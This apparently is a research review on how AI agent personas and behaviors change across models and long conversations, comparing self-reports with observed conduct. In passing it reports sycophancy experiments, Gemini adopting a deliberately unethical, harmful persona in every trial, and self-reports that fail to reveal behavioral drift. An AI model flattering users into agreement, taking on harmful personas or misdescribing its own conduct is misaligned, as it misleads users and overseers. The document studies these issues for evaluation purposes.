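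Every agent in these runs combines a model with a harness, a program such as OpenClaw that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. The researchers excluded some runs, including very short ones and those from models that appeared in only one type of task, then took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. That left 27,803 runs, about 8% of the collection, from 80 models and 50 harnesses. Just over half come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, so the results describe technical work better than conversation.

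The researchers described each run with 318 measurements, or features. Of these, 211 come from labels that the model GPT-OSS-120B gave to the agent's steps, using ten categories of activity such as planning, reasoning and executing. These features record how often each activity occurs, which activities occur together or follow one another, and when in the run they happen. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that measures the use of different kinds of words, such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

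The activity labels are the weakest part of the study. When a person labeled 56 of the same steps, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The person labeled 11 steps as planning, while GPT-OSS-120B labeled 22. Random errors would mostly average out over 947,383 steps. But if GPT-OSS-120B is more likely to label a step as planning when it is written in one model's style than in another's, the error would look like a difference in behavior.

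### Removing the effects of task and harness

A model that ran mostly in a harness that encourages planning would seem to be a keen planner. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted this equation to each feature:

feature value = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

This is called a mixed model because it has both fixed and random effects. Each task type and harness gets its own fixed effect. The language models' effects are random, meaning the analysis treats them as draws from a normal distribution centered on zero.

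Suppose, with invented figures, that model A plans in 60% of its steps in harness X and 45% in harness Y. For model B, the figures are 40% and 25%. If nearly all of A's runs used X and nearly all of B's used Y, the raw averages would differ by almost 35 points. Because both models have some runs in each harness, the equation can attribute 15 points to the harness and 20 to the model. The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects from every run. They excluded harnesses that had run only one model, because the equation can't separate the model's effect from the harness's there.

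The equation assumes that a harness changes every model by the same amount. If a harness made one model plan more and another plan less, that interaction would end up partly in the error and partly in the model effects.

After this adjustment, each feature had to pass three tests:

- **Stability.** The researchers split each model's runs on a task type into random halves and correlated the halves' averages. After a correction for the smaller samples, 2r/(1 + r), the result had to reach .70. This left 179 of the 318 features.
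- **Consistency.** Models that score high on a feature in one type of task should also score high in others. The average correlation between task types had to reach .30, which left 118.
- **Discriminability.** At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models instead of between runs of the same model. This left 79 features, 31 on activities and 48 on language.

The consistency test is easier to pass than it looks, because six of the 12 task types include Terminal-Bench runs and so partly share a format. The last threshold is also low. Differences between models account for 24% of the variance in the share of activity devoted to planning, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's usual behavior, even though averages over many runs differ reliably between models.

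### Six factors

Factor analysis of the models' averages reduced the activity features to two factors and the language features to four.

| Factor | Typical of a high score | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
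| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

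Some of the names are misleading. "Responsible" measures a polite, collaborative way of writing, so an agent that deletes the wrong files could still score high on it. "Talkative" measures sentence form, not length.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, under a plain name and a dated one, apparently because the researchers didn't merge the records. The two entries seem to provide a check on the method. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, which suggests that gaps of this size between two models may mean little. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, with one entry among the highest and the other below average. That factor probably depends on the benchmark or harness as much as on the model. It was also the least stable when the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one task type at a time, whereas the planful and deliberate factors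 hardly changed.

Newer models tend to be more planful (the correlation with release date is .42) and less responsible (−.68), energetic (−.53) and talkative (−.36). An owner who moves from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 switches from the model with the lowest planful score in the sample to one that scores above average, 3.4 standard deviations higher.

Zhao and colleagues think the shift came from training for agent work, which rewards being terse and following a plan. This is plausible, but newer models also tend to run on newer benchmarks, and the adjustment may not fully correct for this. Models that planned more succeeded more often (r = .38), but this may be because newer models both plan more and solve more tasks.

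### Weak links to self-reported personality

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores and found an average absolute correlation of .11. Extraversion correlated at .07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness at .12 with the planful one. Agreeableness and the responsible factor correlated at .20, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. None of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

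Judging from the published p-values, about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average absolute correlation of about .10, so the observed .11 is hardly evidence of a link. But the 95% confidence interval for extraversion runs from roughly −.18 to .31, which just includes .30, the correlation the researchers cite between self-reports and matching behavior in people. The behaviors measured in the models also match the traits only loosely. Writing "Great, I can see" while debugging, for example, is a narrow sign of extraversion. And if response bias causes most of the differences between models' questionnaire scores, as Meyer and colleagues found, those scores were unlikely to predict anything.

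In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the problem comes from using a questionnaire made for people. He wrote 300 items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Three judge models then rated 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday prompts on the same qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies.

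Human and judge-model ratings of the models' behavior correlated moderately, at .51 on average, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report placed it slightly below average on guardedness, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-reports and human ratings, at .40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. The other four correlations were between −.18 and .26 even after correcting for noise in the human ratings.

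On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed better with the judge models (.53) than with people (.18). The only evidence for this difference is one uncorrected test (p = .04). If the difference is real, a tester who validates a persona questionnaire against a judge model may be measuring an idea of good behavior that language models share with each other but not with people.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, offer an explanation for the gap. They gave eight open models questionnaires on values and personality, then calculated how likely each model was to produce prewritten replies to 104 realistic requests. Researchers had previously linked these replies to values and traits by asking people how closely each matched their own thinking.

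Two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, but they correlated at only about .3 with the ranking based on the probabilities of replies. For personality, the questionnaires correlated at an average of .77 with each other and at .11 to .26 with the reply-based ranking. Part of the mismatch may arise because long replies have low probabilities whatever they express, and the published formula doesn't correct for length.

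The models could usually identify the trait a questionnaire item measures, such as agreeableness for "Has a forgiving nature". They could hardly do so for realistic exchanges, such as a dispute over whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average recognition score was between .68 and .84 on the questionnaires and .10 on the exchanges. A model can therefore answer all the agreeableness items consistently because it recognizes the topic, without being consistently agreeable in its replies to users.

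### Persona instructions change self-reports more than behavior

These comparisons mostly concern models without personas. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persona instruction changes both self-reports and behavior in 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several small open models.

One experiment gave a model an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched to the user's side. The other experiment gave a model a persona with strong self-control and measured risk-taking in a card game, where each card the model turned over could bring a gain or a loss. The researchers wrote each persona in three ways.

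The researchers then tried to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds by about 37 to 81, with the other traits held constant. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.38, depending on how the researchers wrote the persona. Risk-taking did not significantly predict the self-control persona, although self-reported self-control clearly did.

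An agreeable character can be kind and still stick to a moral judgment, so a small effect on sycophancy isn't necessarily a failure. The analysis also estimates one average effect for all 12 models. If the persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the effects could cancel out, and the average wouldn't show a difference that an owner changing models needs to know about.

Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with demographic personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. They compared the changes in ten values for eight personas with real differences between groups of Europeans. On the longer values questionnaire, 62 of the 80 changes matched the direction of the human difference. Only 40 did when measured by the probabilities of realistic replies, as many as chance would produce. Reply length can't explain this result, because the comparison uses the same replies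 with and without the persona. However, the changes on the questionnaires were about three times as large as the human differences, so realistic changes in the replies would have been small and hard to detect.

A follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that narrower questions can predict behavior under some conditions. For example, the researchers asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. When 11 models answered such questions and then did the task in the same conversation, self-report and behavior correlated at .40 on average. That average excludes a test of implicit bias, for which the researchers expected a negative correlation. Scores on the Big Five personality traits barely predicted behavior.

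When the questionnaire and the task ran in separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from .67 to .53 for honesty and disappeared for sycophancy, falling from .47 to −.07. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Much of the agreement within a conversation seems to come from the model having just read its own answers. Adding personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation with behavior in any model that had lost it. A tester should therefore use separate conversations for the questionnaire and the task, unless the agent will also answer a questionnaire before starting work.

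Prompts can narrow the gap. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify their assigned traits, work out which ones the situation involved and plan a matching action before deciding. In a single run, this reduced the paper's measure of the gap by an average of 21% across 13 models. On seven of those models, just reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap about four-fifths as much as the full procedure did. Some of the failure may therefore occur because models don't apply their persona to the task, which an owner could partly correct in the specification.

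*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story surrounding an interactive task could override the agent's persona instructions. A test of a model swap should therefore use the same story on both models, and preferably repeat the comparison with several stories.

### Equal self-reports on two models

Yang and colleagues also provide evidence on whether models that report a persona equally well act on it equally well. They gave 14 models personas with each Big Five trait set to 4 (high) or 2 (low) on a five-point scale. The models completed a questionnaire and 11 short decision tasks, in which they chose a number from 0 to 99 and explained the choice. In people, each decision correlates with the trait it is meant to show. The table gives the average distance from the assigned level for four of the models.

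| Model | Self-report | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

In 12 of the 14 models, behavior was further from the persona's assigned level than self-reports were. GPT-4o and MiniMax M2.5 matched the persona about equally well in the questionnaire, but MiniMax's behavior in the tasks was much further from it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-reports were the closest to the persona of all 14 models, but GPT-4o's behavior was slightly closer than DeepSeek's.

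These distances are rough measures. They don't show whether a model overshot or undershot, so two models with equal distances may have different scores. In people, the decisions also correlate only modestly with the traits (.21 to .54), so even a faithful character wouldn't always score exactly 4 or 2.

The correlation between self-report and behavior also varies by model. In the same-conversation test by Kocielnik and colleagues, it averaged .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A higher score on the same questionnaire would therefore predict more of the behavior on Haiku and less of it on Sonnet.

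If a strict persona gets the same firmness score on two models, the owner still doesn't know whether it will refuse the same requests on both. Measurement invariance doesn't solve this problem, because a questionnaire could have equal loadings and intercepts on both models, and its scores could pass an equivalence test, while it measures only how the persona describes itself. Similarly, an agent that restates its commitment to a rule after a model swap may not follow the rule as it did before, so the tester has to compare what the agent does on each model.

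Even behavioral tests on one model don't predict a persona's effect on another very well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time and measured how far this shifted the preference between two answers in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they used one model's shifts to predict another's, the median score was .47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no shift. The models therefore respond to persona text in partly similar ways, but a tester can't assume that an effect will be the same size on the new model as on the old one.

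### What the agent runs leave open

The agent runs were not a controlled persona experiment, because Zhao and colleagues didn't assign the same set of personas to every model. Any instructions built into a harness became part of the harness effect, which they subtracted. To study personas, they would need to run each persona on each model and add a persona effect and a persona-by-model interaction to their equation.

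The model effect estimated from the existing runs is the tendency a persona may have to override. If an owner wants an agent to explain each step before taking it, they can expect Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do much of this anyway, but GPT-5.1 scores 4.6 standard deviations lower on the planful factor. A line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to state its plan might close that gap completely, or GPT-5.1 might follow it for a few steps and then go back to running long batches of commands.

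## The same personas on seven models, at the first reply and after many turns

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran the same personas on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas were adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder) symptoms, and a fourth condition had no persona. The high-symptom persona frequently loses focus, interrupts people and misses deadlines, the moderate one does so sometimes, and the low one rarely. The researchers wrote each persona in three formats: a prose description, a reordered paraphrase, and a list that rates inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity out of 7.

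The first experiment consisted of 3,473 separate conversations, about 50 for each combination of model, persona and format. In each one, the model described a typical workday in the first person and answered a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro then rated every description on the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three rating models, although all 20 came from Claude and Gemini.

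| Persona | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |

Models without a persona reported nearly as many symptoms as models with the moderate persona, but the raters saw hardly any in the descriptions they wrote without a persona. Self-reports again poorly reflected what the models produced.

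The researchers divided the variation in the scores using this equation:

score = overall average + persona effect + model effect + format effect + residual

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. The model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, the format for less than 1%, and the residual for about 7%. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that persona expression "generalizes across models". The order of the personas does generalize, since on all seven models the low persona scored below the moderate one, and the moderate below the high one, on both measures. But an owner who needs a particular level of a trait can't rely on these percentages.

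### What a small model share leaves out

The averages for each model show large differences.

| Model | No persona, self-report | Moderate, self-report | Moderate, observer | High, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT 5.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 22.1 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
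| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 16.5 |

For the moderate persona, the models' averages differ by up to 6.4 points in self-reports and 8.6 in observer ratings. Variation across replications can't explain the larger gap. The highest rating for any of Claude's 147 moderate descriptions was 17.3, which is below GPT 5.1's average.

The model's share of the variance is small partly because the personas are so far apart, with average self-reports ranging from 1.2 to 29.0 on a 36-point scale. We can use the published averages and standard deviations to calculate the model's share within a single persona. Within the moderate persona, the choice of model accounts for about 54% of the variance in observer ratings and 21% in self-reports. Within the high persona, the figures are about 60% and 48%.

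The equation also has no persona-by-model interaction term, so it assumes that a model shifts every persona's score by the same amount. The data don't fit that assumption. Adding the moderate persona lowered Claude's self-report by 2.2 points and raised DeepSeek's by 10.8. Replacing the moderate persona with the high one raised the observer rating by 8.8 points on Claude but only 2.9 on Llama. Without an interaction term, these differences end up in the residual, together with replication variation.

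Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did with the prompt formats. Compared with the prose description, the list of ratings lowered the moderate persona's average self-report by 6.0 points and raised the high persona's by 1.9, yet format accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in self-reports.

Some of the gap in self-reports may come from how each model uses the questionnaire. An invariance test could check this, but four conditions in three formats provide far too few respondents. The observer ratings are easier to compare because the same three raters judged every model's descriptions, though the style or length of a description can still affect its ratings.

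### Shifting all the personas or reordering them

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, distinguishes two ways that changing the model can affect scores. The change can raise or lower all the personas' scores together, or it can shift their scores relative to one another. The invented figures below are the percentage of improper refund requests that three personas refuse on three models.

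| Persona | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Neutral | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Lenient | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Switching from model A to model B lowers every persona's refusal rate by 10 points. A company looking for its strictest persona would choose the same one on both models, but a company that needs at least 75% of improper requests refused could no longer use that persona on B.

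Switching from model A to model C leaves the average refusal rate at 50%, but the strict and neutral personas swap places. If a researcher fitted an equation without an interaction term to A and C, the persona would account for 87.5% of the variance, the model for 0% and the residual for 12.5%. These shares are similar to those in the ADHD study, even though the strict persona refuses 20 percentage points less often on C than on A and is no longer the strictest.

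The model's share of the variance also depends on how far apart the personas' refusal rates are. In the example, the model accounts for 4% of the variance across A and B. If the three personas had instead refused 55%, 50% and 45% of requests on A and 45%, 40% and 35% on B, the same 10-point drop would account for 60%.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives the general formulas for language models that grade students' writing. With personas in place of the students' texts, and only one prompt wording, they become:

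- relative error = V(persona × model)/M + V(run)/(M × R)
- absolute error = relative error + V(model)/M

V stands for the variance from each source, M for the number of models whose scores the tester averages, and R for the number of runs on each model. Relative error matters when the tester only wants to compare personas with one another. Absolute error also includes shifts that affect every persona, so it matters when the tester needs the actual level of the scores. The generalizability coefficient is V(persona) divided by the sum of V(persona) and the relative error. The dependability coefficient uses the absolute error instead. Both equal 1 when there is no error.

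Suppose V(persona) is 80, V(persona × model) is 12, and V(model) and V(run) are 4 each. With one model and one run, the relative error is 16 and the absolute error is 20, so the coefficients are 80/96, or .83, and 80/100, or .80. Ten runs would raise them only to .87 and .83. Averaging over four models would raise them to about .95, but an agent's owner can't do that, because the agent runs on one model at a time.

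Like the variance shares, these coefficients depend on how much the personas differ from one another. If the personas were closer together and V(persona) were 20, the dependability coefficient would fall from .80 to .50 without any change in how the models behave. The variances themselves are more useful to an owner. With these figures, the typical difference between two models running the same persona is √(2 × (4 + 12)), or about 5.7 points, which the owner can compare with an equivalence margin.

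The tutorial also distinguishes between treating the models as random, meaning a sample from all the models someone might use, and as fixed, meaning the only ones of interest. In its simulated data, treating three models as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from .93 to .98, because their disagreements about particular texts then count as part of the true score. Treating them as fixed is reasonable for a researcher who will always average the same three models. It would mislead an owner who is replacing one model with another, because the owner needs to know about those disagreements.

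A variance estimated from a few models is also very uncertain. With three models, the tutorial's estimate of 0.077 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136. With seven models, the interval typically runs from about 0.4 to 4.9 times the estimate, so the 2.6% share in the ADHD observer ratings is compatible with a share above 10% among models in general.

### Cases where the model matters more than the persona

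The relative influence of persona and model also depends on what researchers measure. The ADHD personas list much the same symptoms that the questionnaire asks about, which favors finding a large persona effect. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) measured how many comments an agent's posts attract in a simulated social network, which their personas didn't specify. They took the personas from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and gave each agent a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. They rotated the personas among five open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

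In networks with two models, the model accounted for 10.2% of the variance in comments per post and the persona for 8.6%. With four models, the model accounted for 31.7% and the persona for 5.6%. On average, the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. A classifier identified the model from an agent's word choice 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, although it had more personas than models to choose from.

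Comments are other agents' reactions, so they are only indirect evidence of a persona's disposition. The four-model networks also left out one of the five models, so part of the increase from 10.2% to 31.7% may come from the different mix of models. Still, the result shows that the model's share is not always as tiny as it was in the ADHD study.

If personas come out weaker on a new model, strengthening every trait in the specification by the same amount may not be enough to correct for it. Zhou and colleagues measured how post-training changed the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each consisting of a pretrained network and its post-trained version. In OLMo-3, post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender in all three kinds of task.

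Allowing for such differences predicted OLMo-3's answers to new questions modestly better than applying one multiplier to every attribute, so one multiplier captures a good part of the change. When the researchers borrowed the pattern of differences from another pair and adjusted only its overall strength, the predictions were usually worse than with the single multiplier. A more flexible adjustment removed most of this loss in accuracy but added almost no benefit. An owner would therefore have to measure the rest of the change on the new model.

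### The same personas in three stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* tested personas by what agents did rather than how they described themselves. The researchers built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company, and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game, the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move to another location. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played all three games with ten personas, in 1,890 sessions.

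The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did, and its effects were similar on all three models. Every model read most in the computer story, where reading made up 52 to 63% of its actions, and talked most in the disease story. An agent may seem to keep its character after a model swap only because it is doing the same job. To see what the persona contributes, a tester has to run at least two personas on each model and compare the differences between the personas.

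The researchers then measured whether each persona kept its distinctive behavior when the story changed. For each model and story, they profiled each persona by how it differed from the average of all ten personas on 16 measurements, such as the share of actions spent talking. A persona's consistency score on a model is the average correlation between its profiles across the three pairs of stories. A score of 1 means the persona differs from the others in the same way in every story.

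The confident persona, which trusts its own judgment and commits quickly, had a consistency score of +.73 on Llama, −.06 on GPT-4o and −.15 on GPT-OSS. When the persona labels were shuffled, only 5% of scores exceeded +.33, so the Llama result is unlikely to be chance, while the other two are compatible with no consistency. The most consistent personas also mostly differed from model to model, with rank correlations below .24.

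These scores compare stories within one model, so they don't show whether the confident persona behaves the same way on Llama and GPT-OSS in the same story. Two models could both score highly while expressing the persona differently. But someone who developed this persona on Llama and found it consistent across different kinds of tasks couldn't count on the same consistency after moving to GPT-OSS.

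Personas whose descriptions named concrete actions tended to be more consistent. On GPT-4o, the researchers replaced "conversation" and "discussion" in a sociable persona with abstract phrases such as "collaborative epistemic exchange", and its score fell from +.22 to +.01. But the original score was already within the range of chance, and the new wording is much harder to understand, not just more abstract. A second rewrite lowered the score more, from +.86 to +.37, but elsewhere the paper gives the original persona a score of about zero on GPT-4o. Naming the desired action in a persona specification is sensible advice, but these results are weak evidence that it would help the persona stay consistent across models.

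### Two personas on one model

A tester can also keep the model fixed and change the persona to see how much of the behavior stays the same. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built 17 characters on the same model, with the same tools and memory settings. They compared the advice given by two of the characters, a skeptic who uses humor to resist exploitation and one who is warm and earnest.

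The two personas sounded very different but gave much the same advice. Asked how to respond to a friend's weak novel, both suggested finding out whether the friend wanted feedback or reassurance, starting with what worked, and giving specific notes. When a coworker was taking credit for the user's work, both advised raising it calmly with the coworker and suggested almost the same wording. The skeptic added precautions, such as collecting evidence before going to a manager.

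Brennan and Cheong suggest that the model determines the core of the advice while the persona affects the details. If so, swapping the model could change an agent's decisions without changing its voice, and an owner who judged by the voice might not notice. But their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that nearly any competent adviser would recommend talking to the coworker. Running the two characters on a second model would help, because only advice specific to the first model should change. Each character also answered each prompt only once, in one continuous conversation, so some of the differences may be due to chance or earlier answers.

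A specification may also tell the model what kind of thing it is, and models differ in which identities they accept. When a system prompt described the AI as all of its running copies taken together, most models usually preferred to keep that identity over the alternatives offered, but GPT-5.2 never did. These are stated preferences, so they don't show how well each model would act out the identity.

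### Unequal fading over 18 turns

Two models that express a persona equally well in the first reply may still lose it at different rates. In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with the same ADHD personas and models. In each, the model talked with a neutral partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed the questionnaire again, and the three raters scored the whole conversation so far.

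Self-reports hardly changed. For the high persona, the average self-report rose from 28.2 to 28.4, but the observer rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The moderate persona's observer rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The low persona started with almost no symptoms, so its rating had little room to fall. The table shows the observer ratings for the high persona on each model.

| Model | Turn 6 | Turn 18 | Change |
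|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 18.4 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 18.7 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 | −3.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 11.8 | −4.8 |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 | −5.5 |

The paper's text calls Claude the most stable, but Gemini changed slightly less.

Some of these models would rank in the opposite order if tested only on the first reply. In the single workday descriptions, GPT 5.1 expressed the high persona more strongly than Claude (22.2 versus 18.8), but by turn 18 of the conversations it was 6.7 points below Claude. On the moderate persona, GPT 5.1 went from the highest rating of the seven models in the first experiment to the second lowest at turn 18. The comparison between experiments is rough because one long description and a conversation are different tasks, but within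 the conversations alone, the gap between the two models on the high persona grew from 2.8 to 6.7 points.

GPT 5.1's self-reported score for the high persona stayed at about 26 throughout, so asking the agent whether it still had its assigned traits would not have revealed the change.

Because the raters scored the whole conversation so far, the figures for turn 18 include the early turns. If the raters weighted all turns equally, GPT 5.1's fall from 17.5 to 12.0 would mean a rating of about 9 for turns 7 to 18 alone. The ratings may also have fallen because the conversation moved to topics that gave the persona fewer opportunities to show its symptoms, or because the raters judge long texts differently. The raters' agreement with one another fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. These problems make the overall size of the decline uncertain, but they would explain the differences between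 models only if they affected some models more than others.

In the researchers' analysis, turn number accounted for 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings, although the high persona's rating fell by a fifth between turns 6 and 18. The wide spacing of the personas also makes this share small, and the equation again assumes that ratings change in the same way for every persona and model.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible reasons why personas fade. The system prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows because it becomes a smaller part of the text the model reads. Training may also reward agreeable, expected answers, which would pull a persona back toward ordinary politeness. In either case, personas could fade at different speeds on different models, since models differ in how they weigh distant text and in how strongly their developers trained them toward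 one manner.

### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether fading personas move toward the model's default character. They wrote a sarcastic persona, which mocks the user but gives sound advice, and a cold one, which is formal and shows no empathy. They tested both personas, and a default condition with no persona, on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every combination used the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, for a total of 90,000 replies. The scripts covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health.

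A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities. For the sarcastic persona, the researchers used the scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, and for the cold persona, empathic language and human-likeness. They then calculated how far each reply was from the default character's reply to the same message on the same model:

distance = |persona's score − default character's score|

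Comparing replies to the same message matters because the default character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B along a direction associated with its default assistant character. The model stayed close to that character in conversations about coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

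The table gives the average distances early and late in the conversations of Reani and colleagues.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The sarcastic persona lost about 60% of its distance from the default on DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini but only 4% on Gemini. The cold persona became warmer on all three models, losing 15 to 28% of its distance. A model may therefore hold one persona more steadily than another, so an owner can't judge how well it keeps personas in general by testing only one.

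DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same distances for the sarcastic persona, early and late. Equal distances don't prove equal behavior, because each model has its own default. Even if the two did behave alike, the similarity would mainly be that they lose the persona at the same rate. An owner who wants to keep a character when switching models needs to compare the new model's late replies with both the specification and the old model's replies.

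In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful persona. Gemini adopted it in all 100 trials, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it in all 100, and DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error every time. The test used a single user message, so it is limited evidence about harmful personas in general. Still, Gemini was also the model that kept the sarcastic persona best, which suggests that holding firmly to a specification isn't always desirable.

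Personas faded at different speeds depending on the topic. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona moved toward the default by an estimated 2.45 points in conversations about finance and 1.02 in conversations about entertainment. The cold persona moved most in conversations about mental health, by 1.29 points. Testers comparing two models should therefore use the same mix of topics for both, or a difference caused by topic could look like a difference between models.

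The experiment has several weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three models tested, but it also wrote the user messages and judged the replies. Its scores for human-likeness agreed only moderately with human ratings, which makes the results for the cold persona less certain. The software dropped older messages as a conversation grew, so the models didn't read all 100 turns at once. The user messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated users never reacted to the sarcasm. Real users might object and push the agent toward politeness sooner.

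Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest reinforcing the persona during long conversations. An owner could do this by repeating part of the specification at intervals, but would have to set the interval again after each change of model. A reminder every 20 turns might be unnecessary for the sarcastic persona on Gemini but too infrequent on GPT-4o-mini.

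## One workplace agent run on three models with the same persona and memory

Most persona experiments compare many characters, but an owner usually has a single agent and wants to know how a new model will affect it. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues ran one workplace assistant on three open-weight models from different developers (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and counted how often it followed policy under pressure.

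In the paper's notation, (M, Σ, P), only the model M changes in a swap. The external state Σ consists here of a persona and three memories. The interaction protocol P consists of the scenario and a system prompt that gives the agent's role and its workplace rules. The persona is a character who takes those rules seriously, but the rules themselves come from P.

The persona describes a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" with four principles: it doesn't negotiate over rules, explains its refusals, treats pressure as a warning sign, and documents its reasoning. In the first memory, a manager asked the agent to skip a verification step, and it declined and explained the requirement. In the second, a colleague said everyone else bypassed a certain review, but the agent checked the policy and found the review was required. In the third, the agent was short of time but still completed the paperwork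 and submitted it on schedule.

Each model ran under four conditions:

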